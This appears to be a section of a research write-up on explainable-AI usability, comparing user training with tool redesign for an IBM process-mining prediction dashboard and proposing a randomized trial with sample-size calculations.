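
Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, describe an explanation as an attempt to fill the gap between what people understand and what they need to understand. Training narrows that gap by teaching people more, and redesigning the tool changes how much they have to work out themselves.

Lai and colleagues' experiments suggest that redesign can matter more than training. In the third, the source of the highlights accounted for 13% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 5% for training. In the second, highlights significantly improved accuracy when they used red and green to show whether a word suggested a fake or a genuine review, but not when they showed only how important the word was, even though everyone had a tutorial.

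When lay users in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, Fouilhé and colleagues redesigned their tool to suggest some. In the main study, the chat users took 62% of their questions from these suggestions. Training users to ask questions might also have worked, but every new user would have needed it.

Adding text to a chart is another option. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) cites earlier work by the same team in which a chart with a ChatGPT summary significantly improved comprehension. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examined how language-model explanations affect people's trust in such charts and their perceived understanding of them. Such ratings may not match how well people read the charts. About 59% of the study's 128 online participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, so most were not newcomers.

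Redesigning a tool, like training its users, can improve ratings without improving performance. Lai and colleagues cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which a user-centred design made an image-search tool for medical decisions seem more useful but did not improve performance.

On the IBM dashboard, a legend for the dark bars and a clearer label for "Current Cost > 18.82" would help every user, including those who skip the training. A lesson is a better place to explain that all the bars describe predictions and that removing an influencer might not save the bank any money, because these ideas apply to every chart in the module and are hard to fit in a label.

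Training before a usability test can also hide faults in the tool. If a trainer explains the current-cost bar and everyone then reads it correctly, the developers may see no reason to change its label. They should first watch some untrained people use the tool, fix what they can, and then test training on the improved version.

### First use and daily use

Testing only untrained people may make a tool for daily use look worse than it is. Schrepp advises researchers comparing a new version of a product with the old one to wait until users are familiar with the new version. Otherwise, users' irritation at the change itself may heavily influence their ratings, even if the new version is better.

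However, researchers who wait before testing may miss people who have given up on the tool. The scientist who found the software workshop too demanding had hardly used the software since. Even a tool meant for daily use has to be manageable on the first day, so researchers should test both first use and later use.

### A trial with process analysts

A trial could recruit analysts who know process mining but have never used the predictive module. Everyone would watch the eight-minute video. The researchers would then randomly assign half of them to practice reading explanations for 15 minutes, with feedback and with some predictions that turned out to be wrong. The other half would use the dashboard freely for 15 minutes, because otherwise any benefit could come from the trained group having more time with the software.

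The test would use influencers and cases that the practice had not covered. For example, analysts might practise on the bar for closures by the bank and then explain what the bar for "Back-Office Adjustment Requested" means. Some questions would ask whether a prediction is badly wrong, and for others the right answer would be "cannot tell". The people marking the answers should not know who had the training.

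Participants would rate the difficulty of each task right after completing it and fill in the UEQ at the end. Schrepp recommends giving out the questionnaire before discussing the product with participants, because the discussion could influence their answers. Participants should rate the training separately from the explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) does this with statements such as "The practice section prepared me well for the test section."

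Researchers should screen participants before randomly assigning them, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* did. If they removed people who failed a comprehension check after training, the trained group would lose its weakest members and the training would look more effective than it was. For the same reason, the analysis should include people who gave up. Fouilhé and colleagues kept only participants who finished the study, found at least one workable plan and used the explanations at least once. This mattered less in their comparison of two interfaces, but in a trial of training it could exclude the people the training had not helped.

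The trial would need far more people than the IBM study. A gain of 0.6 would make the module's perspicuity score "good" in both published versions of the benchmark. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain² = 2 × 7.84 × 1.20² / 0.6² ≈ 63

A small correction for estimating the standard deviation (SD) brings this to 64 per group, or 128 in total. The number depends heavily on how much participants agree and how large the gain is. In the table, 0.83 and 1.01 are Schrepp's limits for high and medium agreement.

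| Standard deviation of perspicuity | People per group to detect a gain of 0.6 | People per group to detect a gain of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | about 31 | about 120 |
| 1.01 | about 46 | about 180 |
| 1.20 (IBM study) | about 64 | about 250 |

A gain of 0.6 may be optimistic for 15 minutes of practice. The oilfield study suggests a gap of roughly that size between people with extensive experience and people with none, and limited experience made no clear difference in that study.

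With ten people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 1.6. A gain of that size would raise the module's score to 2.84 on a scale with a maximum of 3, and Schrepp considers average scores above 2 extremely unlikely. The researchers would therefore have learned almost nothing about perspicuity by splitting the 20 IBM participants into trained and untrained groups.

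The same 128 people could also test a redesign. Half of each group would get the current dashboard and half a version with a legend and clearer labels, with 32 people in each of the four combinations. The training and design comparisons would each still have 64 people on each side. The trial would be too small to show reliably whether training helps less on the redesigned dashboard, because detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

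Because the trial would measure both accuracy and perspicuity, it could distinguish several outcomes.

| Accuracy on new questions | Perspicuity | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher with training | Higher with training | People understand the explanations better and find the tool clearer |
| No clear difference | Higher with training | The tool feels clearer, but there is no sign of better understanding |
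| Higher with training | No clear difference, or lower | People understand more, and may also have become aware of the explanations' limits |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | The practice added little to free use, or the trial was too small |

The second outcome would be the most worrying, especially if trained analysts also accepted more of the wrong predictions.

Both groups would take a second test, with new questions of similar difficulty, after a month of ordinary work with the dashboard. If a fifth of the analysts might drop out by then, the researchers should start with 80 per group. They should also record how much each person used the dashboard, since people who dislike it may avoid it.

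If the untrained analysts caught up on both measures after a month, the training would mainly have spared the trained analysts a difficult start. If the untrained analysts instead found the dashboard as clear as the trained analysts did but still misread the bars, daily use would have made them comfortable with the tool without correcting their mistakes. The case for training would then be much stronger than their ratings suggested.
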